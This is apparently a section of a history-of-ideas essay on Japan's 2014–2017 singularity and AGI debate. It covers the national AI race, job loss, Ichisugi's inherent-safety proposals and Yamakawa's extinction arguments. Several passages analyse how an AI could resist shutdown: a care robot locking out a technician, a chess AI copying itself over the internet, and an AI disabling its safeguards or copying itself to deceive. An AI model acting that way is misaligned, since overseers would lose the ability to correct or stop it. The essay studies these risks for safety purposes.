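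Matsuda expected people to use weak AI to extend their own abilities until about 2029. He wrote that the best chess player of the time was a human-computer team. He expected strong AI to follow, which he defined as conscious AI and treated as the same thing as AGI. This definition confuses consciousness with ability. A machine could do a scientist's work without being conscious, and the argument that machines will speed up progress depends only on their ability to do such work.

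The paper's most original argument is that an AI would form its values in conversation with whoever brings it up, as a child does with its parents. Matsuda argued that facts are the same whoever builds the machine, but that there is no absolute standard for what is beautiful or right. In Matsuda's view, Westerners would raise an AI with Christian values and Chinese researchers would raise one that puts China at the centre, so Japan might need a strong AI of its own with *Yamato-damashii*, the "Japanese spirit".

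Matsuda made this argument six months before Stuart Russell used the term "value alignment". It addresses part of the same problem, because Matsuda treated a machine's values as something its makers have to put there. But Matsuda assumed that the machine would learn those values, which the English-language writers doubted, and worried about whose values they would be. In Matsuda's view, the danger came from the machine's makers, or at least from foreign ones.

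Matsuda also described ways that machines themselves could be dangerous. Military robots might malfunction and turn on people, as in the *Terminator* films. Hugo de Garis, a contributor to the 2007 AGI book, predicted "godlike" machines a trillion trillion times as intelligent as a person, which would probably exterminate humanity. Matsuda discussed these possibilities in a few paragraphs at the end and proposed no way to prevent them. His lead article in the 2015 feature, *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence*, again discussed the dangers of superintelligence, along with its politics.

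### The race between nations

By the *WIRED* summit, national decline had become Matsuda's main theme. He told the audience that research spending in the United States, Europe and Japan was in a ratio of 100 to 10 to 1. He said that countries that reached the singularity would gain immense power, while the others would sink to the level of developing countries. "If this continues, Japan's defeat is certain," he said. The same alarm led him to host a discussion series meant to bring about the singularity from Japan, according to a profile in *University Journal*.

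Hiroguchi's article in the 2015 feature, *シンギュラリティのもたらすビジネスインパクト* ("The business impact of the singularity"), made the argument more forcefully (Hiroguchi, 2015). Hiroguchi wrote that the singularity's arrival was not open to debate, because America and Europe were rushing towards it. Hiroguchi's example of a country left behind was India, which had spent almost 300 years behind after Britain beat it to the industrial revolution. Hiroguchi argued that the singularity would be humanity's last revolution, so a country that lost this race could never recover. Contributing to the singularity should therefore come before everything else, whatever the state of Japanese society or one's own company.

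India is a poor example, since Britain also conquered and ruled it. Japan industrialised about a century after Britain and caught up. The only available reason to think this race allows no second chance is the intelligence explosion. If the leader's machines improve themselves faster than anyone can follow, a small lead becomes permanent. The national argument therefore depends on the most uncertain part of the singularity hypothesis.

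Hiroguchi's article also contradicts itself. It says that companies, and perhaps even states, may no longer exist after the singularity. If so, it is hard to see what a nation would gain by reaching it first.

Motoaki Saito offered a way to catch up. His company, PEZY Computing, had built a supercomputer within a year and taken the top three places in a world ranking for energy efficiency. According to Dentsu-ho's second report on the summit, Saito predicted a "pre-singularity" within ten years, in which next-generation supercomputers would raise productivity without limit and free people from all the problems of living. In the extreme case, a nation's power would then equal the capability of its supercomputers and, once AGI existed, the performance of its AGI.

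Saito based his argument on the growth of processing power. He said processors had become a trillion times as powerful between 1971 and 2011 and would reach 1,126 trillion times their 1971 level by 2021. These figures amount to one doubling a year (2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion and 2⁵⁰ about 1,126 trillion). His most ambitious project aimed to fit as many artificial neurons and synapses as a human brain has into 800 cubic centimetres. But this hardware could not think until someone knew how to connect and train its neurons. Matsuda acknowledged this gap when he told the young people in the audience that Saito would build the hardware and that they should write the software.

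Saito and, in 2015, Matsuda thought the danger was that Japan would have too little of the technology. That view conflicts with the worry about the machine itself. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first is no safer than the others, and a race leaves everyone less time to learn how. Hiroguchi called for debate on rules like those for nuclear technology and genetic engineering, and on what to do if a superintelligence claimed rights, but he wanted his readers to join the race first.

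Matsuo also wanted Japan to compete, but in industrial AI. In the NIRA think tank's *人工知能の近未来* ("The near future of AI", 2015), he argued that Japan could win because its AI society had about 3,000 members, compared with some 5,000 in the international one, and language was little handicap in work on algorithms. He thought Japan could catch up in about two years by training a new generation of engineers in deep learning. At the *WIRED* summit he added that American internet companies would keep their lead in AI for advertising and sales, a market of about 6 trillion yen in Japan. He expected machines that could see and move to be worth much more, because they could be used in manufacturing, construction, farming and food processing. His argument did not depend on a singularity, and it did not imply that coming second would be a disaster for Japan.

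### Jobs

The fear of unemployment also does not depend on a singularity. A machine only has to do a job well enough and cheaply enough for an employer to prefer it.

Matsuda's 2014 paper described two earlier waves of technological unemployment, one during the industrial revolution and one when industrial robots spread in the 1980s. New jobs appeared both times. Matsuda expected a third wave to be worse because it would come faster and affect office workers as well as drivers and labourers. New jobs are little help to people who cannot learn the skills for them in time. Cheaper production could in principle make everyone rich, but Matsuda thought a few owners would keep the gains and that reforming society to prevent this would be extremely hard.

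At the first SIG-AGI workshop, Sakurai concluded that machines would outcompete human workers. He wanted AGI researchers and social scientists to redesign society together before that happened. Hiroguchi expected less need for engineers, designers, doctors and teachers.

The mathematician Noriko Arai directed a project to find out whether a robot could get into the University of Tokyo, and her team had tested its system on mock entrance exams for two years. Japanese exams use a standard score with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Arai told NIRA that the system scored about 50 in each subject and that, with a good choice of subjects, it had an 80 percent chance of getting into 80 percent of private universities.

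Arai expected the score to reach 53. She thought that machines at that level might replace only about 30 percent of white-collar jobs, but that a score above 55 or near 60 would mean a different society. If scores follow a bell curve, 53 is higher than about 62 percent of candidates' scores, 55 is higher than 69 percent and 60 is higher than 84 percent. A few points make a large difference because so many people score close to the average. Her inference from exams to jobs is weak because office workers do much that no entrance exam tests.

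In Arai's account, large employers could either protect their staff and become less competitive, or use AI to remove the middle of their workforce. She also worried that families would stop paying for higher education if it led only to jobs that a machine could do. For everyone in this part of the debate, the danger came from owners and employers using machines that worked as intended. Matsuo welcomed replacing workers with machines because Japan, which was ageing and short of workers, needed productivity-raising machines more than countries with plenty of labour did.

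### Does progress explode once machines match people?

Tsukamoto's editorial gives the clearest short statement of the link between human-level machines and the singularity. He wrote that most people have imagined a computer cleverer than they are, but tend to overlook that it would do science and that scientific progress would then suddenly accelerate. He argued that if such a computer is possible, this acceleration necessarily follows.

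Machines that match people could do science, but an intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow, because the remaining problems may get harder too quickly. The same objection weakens Good's argument.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine takes two years to double its own research speed, and that each further doubling takes *d* times as much work as the last. The machine is twice as fast each time, so the *n*th doubling takes

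2 × (*d*/2)ⁿ⁻¹ years

If *d* is 1.5, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, about 1.1 years and so on. Any number of them would fit within eight years, so progress explodes until it reaches a physical limit. If *d* is 2, every doubling takes two years and progress is exponential, which is roughly how computing hardware had improved for decades. If *d* is 3, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 years, and progress slows down even though the machines keep improving.

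Tsukamoto gave no reason to expect one value of *d* over another. Matsuda relied on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which is an observation about past technology. It suggests that *d* has been manageable so far, as the number of human researchers has grown, but it doesn't establish what will happen later.

Thinking is also only part of research. If half the time in a drug project is spent on trials that nobody can hurry, a machine that thinks infinitely fast can at most halve the total. This limit matters less for software, where a machine can run most experiments on a computer, than for the new energy sources and cures that the enthusiasts promised.

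Hideyuki Tokuda of Keio University, who had interviewed Kurzweil for NHK, raised a related doubt in *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* ("Points at issue about the singularity"). He found it plausible that technology would keep accelerating, but not that laws and institutions would (Tokuda, 2015). Robots could already walk on two legs, but Japanese traffic law had no category for them except "vehicles", so anyone who wanted to send one down a public road had to fit it with brake lights and indicators. Kurzweil did not share Tokuda's doubt, and when asked for a signed card after the interview, he wrote "Accelerating" on it.

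Tokuda's objection works well against Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which people merge with machines and society accepts the result. It is weaker against Good's version, because software improving itself in a data centre would not require a new law, and slow institutions would make it harder to stop.

Matsuo told NIRA that a scenario in which "AI creates AI" was hard to imagine, even if AI exceeded the human brain. This view has not held up. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. Tsukamoto was therefore right that capable machines would go on to do science, though how sharply the curve bends still depends on *d*.

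### The sceptics

Matsuo argued more broadly that machines had no prospect of conquering people. He said that AI is by nature a subsystem of human society, in which people set a purpose and the AI finds a good way to achieve it. People use AI as a tool, and he said that this relation would never reverse.

Matsuo's argument is a fair answer to films in which a machine develops ambitions of its own. But it does not address Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off because someone gave it a purpose. A machine can pursue the goal it was given and still do harm if the goal was badly chosen or leaves something out. Matsuo's argument also does not rule out people choosing bad purposes for machines, a problem he had reason to consider as chair of JSAI's ethics committee.

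The other experts in the NIRA collection were mostly calm too. Osamu Sakura, who studies science and society at the University of Tokyo, pointed out that cars already outrun people and that humanity has always developed through the things it makes. The car analogy is only partly reassuring, because a car does not choose where to go. Sakura did fear that small mistakes would cause accidents, and that the public would go along with the technology without deciding what it wanted. Masakazu Kobayashi, a technology analyst, worried about missiles that select their own targets, a danger that lies with the people who deploy them. Arai compared deep learning to a standard statistical method for summarising data, and said it could not come to understand meaning or make better rational decisions than people. Language models have since made much of her argument outdated.

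Unlike the others, Tsukamoto thought AI was close to overtaking people and that something might turn it malicious. He proposed developing it through wearable devices, so that people would become cleverer along with their machines and keep them under the brain's control. This would work only as long as the person still contributed something. If the machine did better alone, its owner would have a reason to stop involving the person.

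Yukio-Pegio Gunji of Waseda University was one of two contributors to the 2015 feature who had more unusual doubts. In *シンギュラリティ:微動だにせず* (roughly, "Singularity: not budging an inch"), Gunji (2015) argued that people fear being replaced only because they measure everything on one scale. A computer can beat a person where there is a single standard, as in shogi. But when two people eat a grilled saury, neither experiences its taste better than the other, and nobody would stop eating saury because a computer could taste it. For the same reason, Gunji considered uploading a mind to a computer an illusion.

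Gunji's argument concerns whether a machine could make a person's life pointless. It has little bearing on whether machines could take people's jobs or harm them. He may well be right about saury, but an employer can compare a clerk with a program by cost, and an army has other scales. Gunji accepted that intelligent robots would intrude on society, but he thought living things were used to intrusions.

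The science fiction writer Hōsuke Nojiri (2015) argued in *フェルミのパラドックスとシンギュラリティ* ("The Fermi paradox and the singularity") that the search for alien civilisations could provide evidence about the singularity. He reasoned that a civilisation that had passed through the singularity would be practically immortal and could spread across the galaxy in a billion years, even at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old, so if such a civilisation takes 5 billion years to develop, the first ones have had 8 billion years to reach us. If people search long enough and find nobody, then either there are no other civilisations or none of them reaches the singularity.

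The test is clever but weak, because life might be rare, and then the silence would not be evidence about the singularity. Nojiri also imagined that the visitors' probes would be no bigger than a smartphone and might pass the earth once in a thousand years, so astronomers would probably miss them. He admitted that nobody could show the singularity to be feasible, only that it breaks no law of physics. When people said it was impossible within 30 years, he asked whether they thought it was also impossible within 10,000 years.

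### The dates

| Forecast | AGI | Superintelligence or singularity | Years ahead in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, followed by Matsuda | 2029 | 2045 | 14 and 30 |
| WBAI | 2030 | – | 15 |
| Experts' median, as Goertzel reported it | 2040 | 2060 | 25 and 45 |

The dates refer to slightly different things. Kurzweil's 2029 is the year he predicted a computer would pass the Turing test. WBAI's 2030 was partly a target for its own work. Goertzel reported a median from surveys and said he personally expected AGI within his lifetime and a shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence.

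Dentsu-ho's reporter took Goertzel's figures as a sign that experts agreed AGI would come and debated only when. This overstated the agreement, because a median does not show how many people answered "never" or did not answer, and several of the sceptics above were established researchers.

All the AGI dates in the table also fit the pattern Arakawa and colleagues warned of in 2014, in which AGI is always a few decades away. A forecast 15 to 25 years ahead is near enough to attract money and attention, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

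The warning applies better to some of these forecasts than to others. Each new survey of experts can put AGI another 25 years away, but Kurzweil published the date 2029 in 2005 and was still using it in 2015. His date may still be wrong, but a fixed date can be tested. A record of bad forecasts is evidence against the forecasters' methods, not evidence that AGI is far away. Given what language models can now do, the dates around 2030 look much more plausible than the cautious 2040.

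### After the summit

The AGI researchers openly associated their work with the singularity. In March 2015, two of SIG-AGI's future officers and the economist Tomohiro Inoue published *汎用人工知能が技術的特異点を巻き起こす* ("AGI will bring about the technological singularity"). Others tried to move past the question of whether the singularity was possible. Hori (2015), in *How should we advance the research and development of AI*, explicitly set it aside and proposed design principles for AI research.

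The debate broadened without becoming much more precise. In July 2016 NIRA complained that Japan was watching Westerners settle the questions about AI when it should be taking part, and analysed 192 short essays from the American website *Edge* to identify topics for discussion. By the end of 2017 the meaning of "singularity" had started to change. The introduction to a panel by Inoue, Saito and colleagues (2017), *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?*, describes machines surpassing people as only one element of the singularity and "exponential thinking" about business as its essence. *Viewing Singularity from Various Perspectives* (2018), a JSAI conference paper, criticised discussions as vague or limited to a single point of view, with speakers defending their own positions.

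JSAI's journal, which had printed the Fujitsu talks in 2013, was a natural place for a more careful debate. In 2017, Yamakawa announced that the journal would run a series of discussions on the singularity.

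## Safety proposals from the AGI researchers and their circle

A few of the people who wanted to build AGI, and some social scientists close to them, proposed ways to make it less dangerous. Most speakers in the singularity debate argued about whether and when AGI would come and who would own it. Ichisugi made the most concrete safety proposals, in the two-page paper from JSAI's 2014 convention in which he argued that AGI was feasible.

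### What makes an artificial brain dangerous

Ichisugi expected an artificial brain to have much the same abilities as a natural one and to solve problems about as well as a person does. A robot that grew up among people would pick up common sense, starting with simple facts like the noise things make when they collide. If people have free will, self-awareness and creativity, the machine would have them to the same degree.

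The machine would differ mainly because it had no biological limits. Its speed and memory would depend only on how much its owner spent on hardware. Ichisugi was more worried that it would have no natural lifespan and could easily copy and change itself. He called these features sources of serious danger but did not explain how they would cause harm.

A program that has learned to deceive its owner could be harder to stop than a human fraudster, who eventually dies and has to train any successors from scratch. The program could be copied a thousand times in a day, with every copy deceiving in the same way, and switching one off would leave the rest running. Self-modification undermines testing because an engineer's results from Monday may no longer apply if the machine rewrites part of itself on Tuesday.

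Copying also makes Ichisugi's forecast of roughly human ability less reassuring. A thousand copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, could do 10,000 years of human thinking in a year, even if none was cleverer than a person. Ichisugi had listed the ingredients of Good's intelligence explosion but had not discussed the explosion.

### Rewards and self-preservation

Evolution gave animals emotions and desires that help them leave offspring. Ichisugi saw no need to copy these into a machine that exists to be useful, and proposed designing its rewards so that it feels something like pleasure when it does its intended tasks well. Engineers might also make physical shocks unpleasant to a robot so that it avoids breaking itself. This aversion could grow into a desire for self-preservation, so Ichisugi wanted engineers to make it no stronger than necessary and to put service to people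 first.

An example with invented numbers shows what this means. A care robot earns 10 points for catching someone who stumbles and loses *w* points for each unit of damage to itself. If a catch usually causes 4 units of damage, its total is

10 − 4*w*

Catching the person gains the robot 6 points when *w* is 1 but loses it 2 points when *w* is 3, in which case it does better by standing clear. Ichisugi advises keeping *w* low, but high enough that the robot doesn't fall down the stairs through carelessness.

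However, a robot with a low *w* may still resist being switched off. Suppose *w* is zero and the robot earns 10 points for each day of good service. A technician wants to switch it off for a week. The robot earns nothing that week if it lets the technician in, and 70 points if it locks the door and keeps working. If it can plan that far ahead, it has a reason to lock the door, even though nobody gave it a desire to preserve itself. The engineer could give it the same 10 points for each day in the workshop, but then it would have no reason to avoid faults.

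This is the same problem as with Omohundro's chess robot, and Ichisugi's paper does not address it. Yamakawa described it the following year in the August 2015 interview with Dentsu-ho, crediting Omohundro. He said an AI told only to win at chess might copy itself over the internet, because it cannot gather knowledge while it is switched off. He called this an important warning against treating AI as a tool and simply giving it a goal.

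### Inherent safety

Ichisugi took his main safety principle, inherent safety (本質安全), from machine engineering. Under this principle, engineers should reduce a hazard at its source and not only guard against it. He cited the safety engineer Masao Mukaidono, who had explained the reasoning in *ものづくり安全とその基本* ("The basics of safety in manufacturing") a few months after the earthquake and nuclear accident of March 2011. Every machine eventually breaks and every person, however careful, eventually makes a mistake, so engineers should make the machine safe before they rely on anyone's attention (Mukaidono, 2011).

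The Japanese standard JIS B 9700 turns this into three steps. Takashi Inoue of Kanagawa's public technology institute applied them to care robots in *生活支援ロボットの安全性評価に関する検討* ("A study of safety assessment for life-support robots"). The designer first changes the machine itself to remove or reduce the hazard, then adds guards and protective devices, and finally tells the user about the remaining risks. For an electric saw, this could mean choosing a slower blade, then fitting a cover, then printing a warning.

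A moving machine's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 4-kilogram robot arm moving at 2 metres a second carries 8 joules. At half a metre a second it carries 0.5 joules, a sixteenth as much, so it will do far less harm if a sensor fails and it hits someone.

Ichisugi extended the principle from energy to intelligence. He wrote that robots on the market should have no more physical, learning or reasoning ability than they need. This was an original way to think about AGI. A good argument for it, which he did not make in the paper, is that an intelligent machine, unlike a saw, might try to remove its safety cover. Guards are therefore less reliable against such a machine, and reducing the hazard at its source matters more.

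But intelligence is harder to limit than energy. Engineers can measure energy in joules, but reasoning ability has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what the minimum a robot needs is. A slower arm is safer, but a less intelligent robot can be more dangerous, for example if it cannot tell a toddler from a cushion.

### Hazardous goods and weapons

Ichisugi divided the dangers of technology into accidents, which include machines running out of control, and deliberate misuse. To reduce both, he wanted governments to treat highly intelligent robots as potential hazardous goods and weapons, and to regulate their development, manufacture and possession. The hazardous goods label roughly corresponds to accidents, since goods such as fuel can explode even when their owner is careful, and the weapons label to misuse.

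This was a strong demand from someone who wanted to build such machines, at a time when most AI researchers did not think them worth regulating. It would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count fuel tanks and guns, but the dangerous part of an intelligent robot is software, which Ichisugi himself had said was easy to copy. He also did not say how intelligent a robot must be for the rules to apply.

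The proposal also conflicts with the open development that WBAI adopted the following year, because a government cannot control who has a program that its makers have already published.

### Short, medium and long-term risks

At the *WIRED* singularity summit in September 2015, Ichisugi sorted the risks by when they would arise. According to Dentsu-ho, he said the short-term danger would come from people who used AI for weapons or crime, or to dominate the world. He said it was inconceivable that AI itself would wipe out humanity in the short term, because it would be only a tool.

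In the medium term, AI would surpass human intelligence and become both more useful and more dangerous. Ichisugi warned that an out-of-control AI might disable all of its own safety measures. This goes beyond the 2014 paper, where loss of control appears only as one kind of accident, because a machine in a factory accident doesn't usually work out how to disable its emergency stop. He seems not to have explained why a machine would disable its safeguards, but the reward example above gives one possible reason.

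Ichisugi thought that AI could not succeed humanity in the long term if people degenerated or died out, because artificial things lack the resilience of living ones and would probably perish. He concluded that people had to remain in charge of AI and keep using it.

This fits badly with the earlier warning about machines that do not age and can copy themselves. The two could be reconciled if machines needed people to run the power stations and chip factories that computers depend on, but an AGI that could do any human job could run those too. Ichisugi's argument therefore holds only for machines much less capable than the ones he hoped to build.

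### A household robot and a research assistant

Ichisugi's measures work well for a household robot, such as one that carries laundry, loads the dishwasher and picks things up from the floor.

The robot lifts nothing heavier than a 5-kilogram basket, so it does not need motors strong enough to lift a person, and its arms can move slowly. It has to learn where the plates go and what the family calls each room, but its maker can let it store these facts and keep it off the internet. Clearing a table requires planning only a few minutes ahead, so the robot doesn't need to reason about next week. This limit also solves the problem of the locked door, because a robot that cannot foresee the technician's visit has no reason to prevent it.

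The maker can store the control program in memory that the robot cannot alter, which makes it much harder for the robot to copy or modify itself. The maker can also reward the robot for finishing chores and penalize it slightly for collisions. The last of the three steps is to provide a stop button and a manual. The family loses very little, because it doesn't need the robot to move pianos or study chemistry.

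Yoshihiro Nakabo, a robot-safety specialist at AIST, Ichisugi's institute, described two kinds of harm that slow arms do not help prevent. In his 2026 report to Japan's AI Safety Institute, *ロボティクスSWG活動報告* ("Activity report of the robotics subgroup"), he wrote that a robot that talks can upset people with inappropriate remarks or lead them into doing something unsafe. The subgroup followed this in July 2026 with a guide to evaluating the safety of AI robots, AISI Japan's *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026).

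Suppose scientists want a general research assistant, a program that can design a cheaper battery or find a treatment for a rare disease. Limiting its physical strength would not make it safer because it has no body. It could do harm through what it writes, what it persuades people to do, or any laboratory equipment it controls.

Limiting what it learns makes it safer but much less useful. Suppose there are 20 fields of science, and solving a problem takes knowledge of three of them, which nobody can identify in advance. If the maker restricts the assistant to 10 fields, the chance that it knows all three is

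(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.105

An AI with half the knowledge can solve only about a tenth of the problems. Its maker could leave out only the most dangerous subjects, such as how poisons work, but a scientist looking for a new medicine may need that knowledge.

Limiting the assistant's reasoning would also make it less useful to scientists, who want it to find ideas they would not have had themselves and to plan experiments that take months. An assistant that can plan months ahead can also foresee being switched off. Limits on copying and self-improvement would reduce its usefulness too, because running many copies would be one of its main attractions and improving its own methods is a normal part of research.

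Ichisugi's rule is easiest to apply to machines that do not have to be general. A designer can work out what "no more than they need" means only by knowing the machines' tasks, and an AGI is supposed to handle tasks its designers did not foresee. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published later in 2014, calls much the same measure "stunting" and describes a similar dilemma. A machine that is stunted too little may still find a way to become more intelligent, while one that is stunted too much is just another unintelligent program.

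Ichisugi's rule covers only robots on the market, so he could consistently have allowed a powerful research assistant to operate under licence in a few laboratories, much as governments let some laboratories keep dangerous germs. But that would give up inherent safety for the most dangerous machines. Their safety would depend on guards, rules and human attention, which Mukaidono wanted engineers to rely on only after making the machine itself as safe as possible.

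### Redesigning society

Even if all of Ichisugi's safety measures worked, AGI might still put most people out of work. He recognised this, writing that AGI would make humanity enormously rich only if people shared the wealth properly and solved the shortage of resources. Seiichiro Sakurai of Meiji Gakuin University made mass unemployment the central risk in his paper at SIG-AGI's first workshop in December 2015.

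The joint redesign of society that Sakurai called for would change institutions rather than the machines themselves. This makes sense if the harm comes from machines that do exactly what their owners want, but it doesn't address machines that fail to do so. Sakurai was still working on related questions a decade later. In *社会情報学とELSI* (2025) ("Social informatics and ELSI"), his slides on the ethical, legal and social side of technology, he asked whether an age of AGI and superintelligence would come.

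The economist Tomohiro Inoue gave the same workshop a more exact version of the problem. In *第二の大分岐* (2015) ("The second great divergence"), he assumed that AGI could replace human labour completely and concluded that this would produce what economists call an AK economy. In the textbook form of this model, output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*

where *K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *A* is how much each unit of capital produces. Labour doesn't appear. In an ordinary economy, extra machines become less and less useful without extra workers to run them. In an AK economy the machines also do the workers' part, so twice as much capital produces twice as much output.

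The growth rate is the share of output that people invest, multiplied by *A*, minus the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose people invest 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and *A* is 0.3. The economy grows by 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 2.5 percent a year. If better AI raises *A* to 0.4, growth doubles to 5 percent.

Inoue expected growth to keep accelerating while the employment rate and labour's share of income fell towards zero, so that nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. He therefore proposed a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to support people who own no capital.

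In his April 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa also suggested a basic income of 70,000 to 80,000 yen a month for each person. Paying the middle of that range to Japan's roughly 127 million people would cost about 114 trillion yen a year, or about a fifth of the country's economic output at the time. A fast-growing AK economy could soon afford this, but many people might lose their jobs before growth took off. Yamakawa also thought inequality could make war more likely, since people left behind could turn against the system.

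### Talking about risk before a crisis

Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo studies the relationship between science and society, and in 2014 she co-founded AIR, a study group on AI and responsibility. In her paper for the SIG-AGI workshop, *Artificial General Intelligence: between Ideal and Real* (2015), she argued that AGI could change how people live and what they value, so many kinds of people should take part in the research from an early stage. She also recommended that risk management and risk communication begin before any crisis.

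The maker of the household robot could apply this advice by meeting families, care workers and insurers before the first sale and agreeing with them on what the robot may record and who pays if it hurts someone. The same meeting would be much harder after a serious accident, because the maker would be defending itself and the families would have less reason to trust it.

Ema had given a fuller argument at JSAI's convention earlier that year, in *Artificial Intelligence and Future Society* (2015). Its main claim is that researchers may be to blame for harm they did not foresee if they should have tried to find out about it. Ema warned that they would no longer be able to excuse themselves by saying the technology was still under development.

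She thought AI researchers were especially likely to underestimate their effect on society. The field had never agreed on what AI is, and some of its leaders described it as something nobody had yet seen. This encouraged researchers to explore freely, but it also made it easy for them to think of the consequences as someone else's responsibility.

Ema drew on earlier experience with other technologies. American researchers began studying ethical, legal and social questions alongside the Human Genome Project in 1990. From about 2010, Europeans promoted responsible research and innovation, which brings policymakers and the public into discussions early in the research. Ema wanted Japanese researchers to ask what kind of future they wanted as well as what would happen.

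Her proposal is better developed as a process for discussion than as a safety measure. She wanted to prepare for problems without restraining the field's pioneering spirit, but did not say what should happen if participants concluded that some research was too dangerous to continue. That case is the hardest, and researchers and the public are most likely to disagree about it.

### When many people can destroy everyone

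Yamakawa's 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute contains the group's most detailed argument about human extinction. He asked readers to imagine people spread over a large field with bamboo spears, who might kill many of their neighbours but would be unlikely to kill everyone. He then imagined the same people in a small room with bombs, where any one of them could kill them all. Ten people might watch and trust one another, he said, but he could not imagine trusting 10 billion.

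Better technology gives more people weapons that could destroy humanity, and by making travel and communication faster it also removes the protection of distance. Defences improve too, but usually in response to a new weapon. Yamakawa concluded that there would inevitably be periods when people had these weapons and no adequate defence against them. AI would speed this up by helping people develop weapons, and an AI that made its own decisions could also use them itself.

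Yamakawa suggested estimating humanity's "half-life" from the number of people able to end it and the share who would want to. He did not work through the calculation, but it is simple if each person decides independently. With *N* people who each have a small probability *p* of acting in a given year, the half-life is about

0.69 / (*N* × *p*) years

If *p* is one in a million, the half-life is about 69,000 years with 10 such people and about 25 days with 10 million.

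The exact figures mean little because nobody knows *p*, and Yamakawa doubted how useful such an estimate would be once it included the people who would try to stop an attack. The calculation still shows why he worried about the size of *N*. Better education or policing might make *p* ten times smaller, but this would not offset a millionfold increase in *N*.

Yamakawa offered several partial remedies. He wanted to use AI to advance space exploration, because settling space would restore the protection of distance. He expected international bodies and governments to oversee AI, with some AI systems monitoring others. At a government forum in March 2017, he had also suggested a network kill switch for AI running in the cloud, which would help only if the program had not already copied itself elsewhere.

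His argument also strengthens the case against WBAI's policy of openness. If the greatest danger is that too many people gain destructive power, releasing a capable AGI to everyone could increase that danger. Yamakawa admitted he had no strategy to ensure complete safety.

### An ecosystem of people and public AIs

In July 2015, Yamakawa described a good future as an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents", or EcSIA. People with technologically enhanced abilities would live alongside many public AIs. A superintelligence would balance the happiness of every person against the survival of humankind. No human could fully understand the ecosystem, but people would set its basic direction and everyone would get a proper share of the benefits.

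Yamakawa had explained the need for balance to Dentsu-ho that August. People may be happier when they are alike and get along, he said, but a uniform population dies out more easily than a diverse one, because one disaster can defeat everyone in the same way. But being different is not always pleasant for the individual. He hoped advanced AI would find a better compromise than people could.

The proposal leaves the question of control largely open. People might be able to choose EcSIA's goals without understanding how it works, but they might then not notice if it stopped pursuing them. It is also unclear who would be in charge. The full transcript puts the balance under the "purview" of a superintelligence, which suggests supervision, while the edited version in the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) changes this to "support".

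Yamakawa also thought that an AI built like a brain would be more likely to share human behaviour and values, and that people would find it easier to communicate with, even after it surpassed them. He gave the example of an AI that looks after children and has to understand their feelings, which he considered equivalent to value alignment. But a swindler can understand people's feelings without caring about them, and human values include cruelty, greed and the desire to dominate, so a faithful copy could be dangerous. Ichisugi's plan to replace human desires with ones designed for service would avoid some of the bad values, but it would also lose some of the likeness that Yamakawa was counting on. Yamakawa had told Dentsu-ho in 2015 that this likeness might not last once AIs began to design their successors.

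The two also disagreed about what should survive in the long run. Ichisugi did not think AI could replace humanity. Yamakawa said, as a very personal view, that intelligence itself was worth preserving, whether in people, machines or other organisms. He imagined sending hardy life into space so that intelligence might evolve again elsewhere. If the goal is the survival of intelligence, a future without humans need not count as a complete failure. That makes the goal easier to reach, but safety measures that meet it would not necessarily protect people.

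### Whether it was too early

The interviewers asked Yamakawa about a well-known disagreement between Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, and Stuart Russell. Ng had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, since it is hard to build safeguards for a machine whose design nobody knows. Russell had replied that people were spending billions on moving to Mars without planning what to breathe.

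Yamakawa agreed with Russell and said it was "not at all too early". He thought people expect steady progress, so they misjudge technology that advances exponentially. They also tend to assume that things will stay all right because they have been all right so far, which psychologists call normalcy bias.

Yamakawa's forecast gave him a stronger reason to work on safeguards early, because if he was right, there would be almost no time to develop them after AGI arrived. WBAI expected AGI around 2030, and Yamakawa thought it might then take days or months to reach an intelligence equal to all of humanity, not the 16 years that Kurzweil allowed. The first AGI could work as an AI researcher, and its owners could run many copies around the clock. Computer shogi programs had gone from the level of the best players to far beyond it in only a few years, with just a handful of human programmers developing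 them.

Yamakawa could also have answered Ng by pointing to the whole brain architecture itself. Someone who plans to build AGI from modules arranged like brain regions already knows part of its design, and can ask what the reward module should value or how to isolate that module from the others. WBAI's researchers were well placed to start on these questions, but most of the research they published up to 2017 was about making the modules work.

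### The proposals beside English-language ideas

The table compares the proposals with English-language ideas, whether or not the proposals used the English terms. The most important omission concerns how a harmless goal can lead to harmful conduct. Yamakawa described this problem in 2015, but neither he nor Ichisugi proposed a way to design against it.

| Proposal | Nearest concept in English | What matches | What is missing |
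|---|---|---|---|
| Ichisugi: guard against machines that do not age and can copy and change themselves | Intelligence explosion | Self-change is a source of danger | Each improvement may make the next one easier |
| Ichisugi: reward service and keep self-preservation weak | Friendly AI and instrumental convergence | Designers choose the goals, and self-preservation is a hazard | A machine that only wants to serve may still resist being switched off |
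| Ichisugi: give robots no more ability than they need | Stunting | The machine's own ability is the hazard | A way to limit ability without losing generality |
| Ichisugi: regulate intelligent robots as hazardous goods and weapons | Regulation of dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses | The rules cover accidents and misuse | A threshold, and a way to control software that anyone can copy |
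| Ichisugi: expect that AI may disable its safeguards | The control problem | Guards may fail against a more intelligent machine | A reason why the machine would do this, and a way to prevent it |
| Sakurai: redesign society around lost jobs | Technological unemployment | Machines can do harm while working as intended | Machines that do not work as intended |
| Ema: discuss risks before a crisis | Responsible research and innovation | The public takes part early | Technical measures, and a rule for when to stop |
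| Yamakawa: limit the spread of destructive power | Existential risk | Human extinction is a separate concern from smaller disasters | A reason why an AI might cause it without anyone's ill will |
| Yamakawa: build an ecosystem of people and public AIs | Friendly AI | A superintelligence has human welfare among its goals | A way to give it those goals and check that it keeps them |
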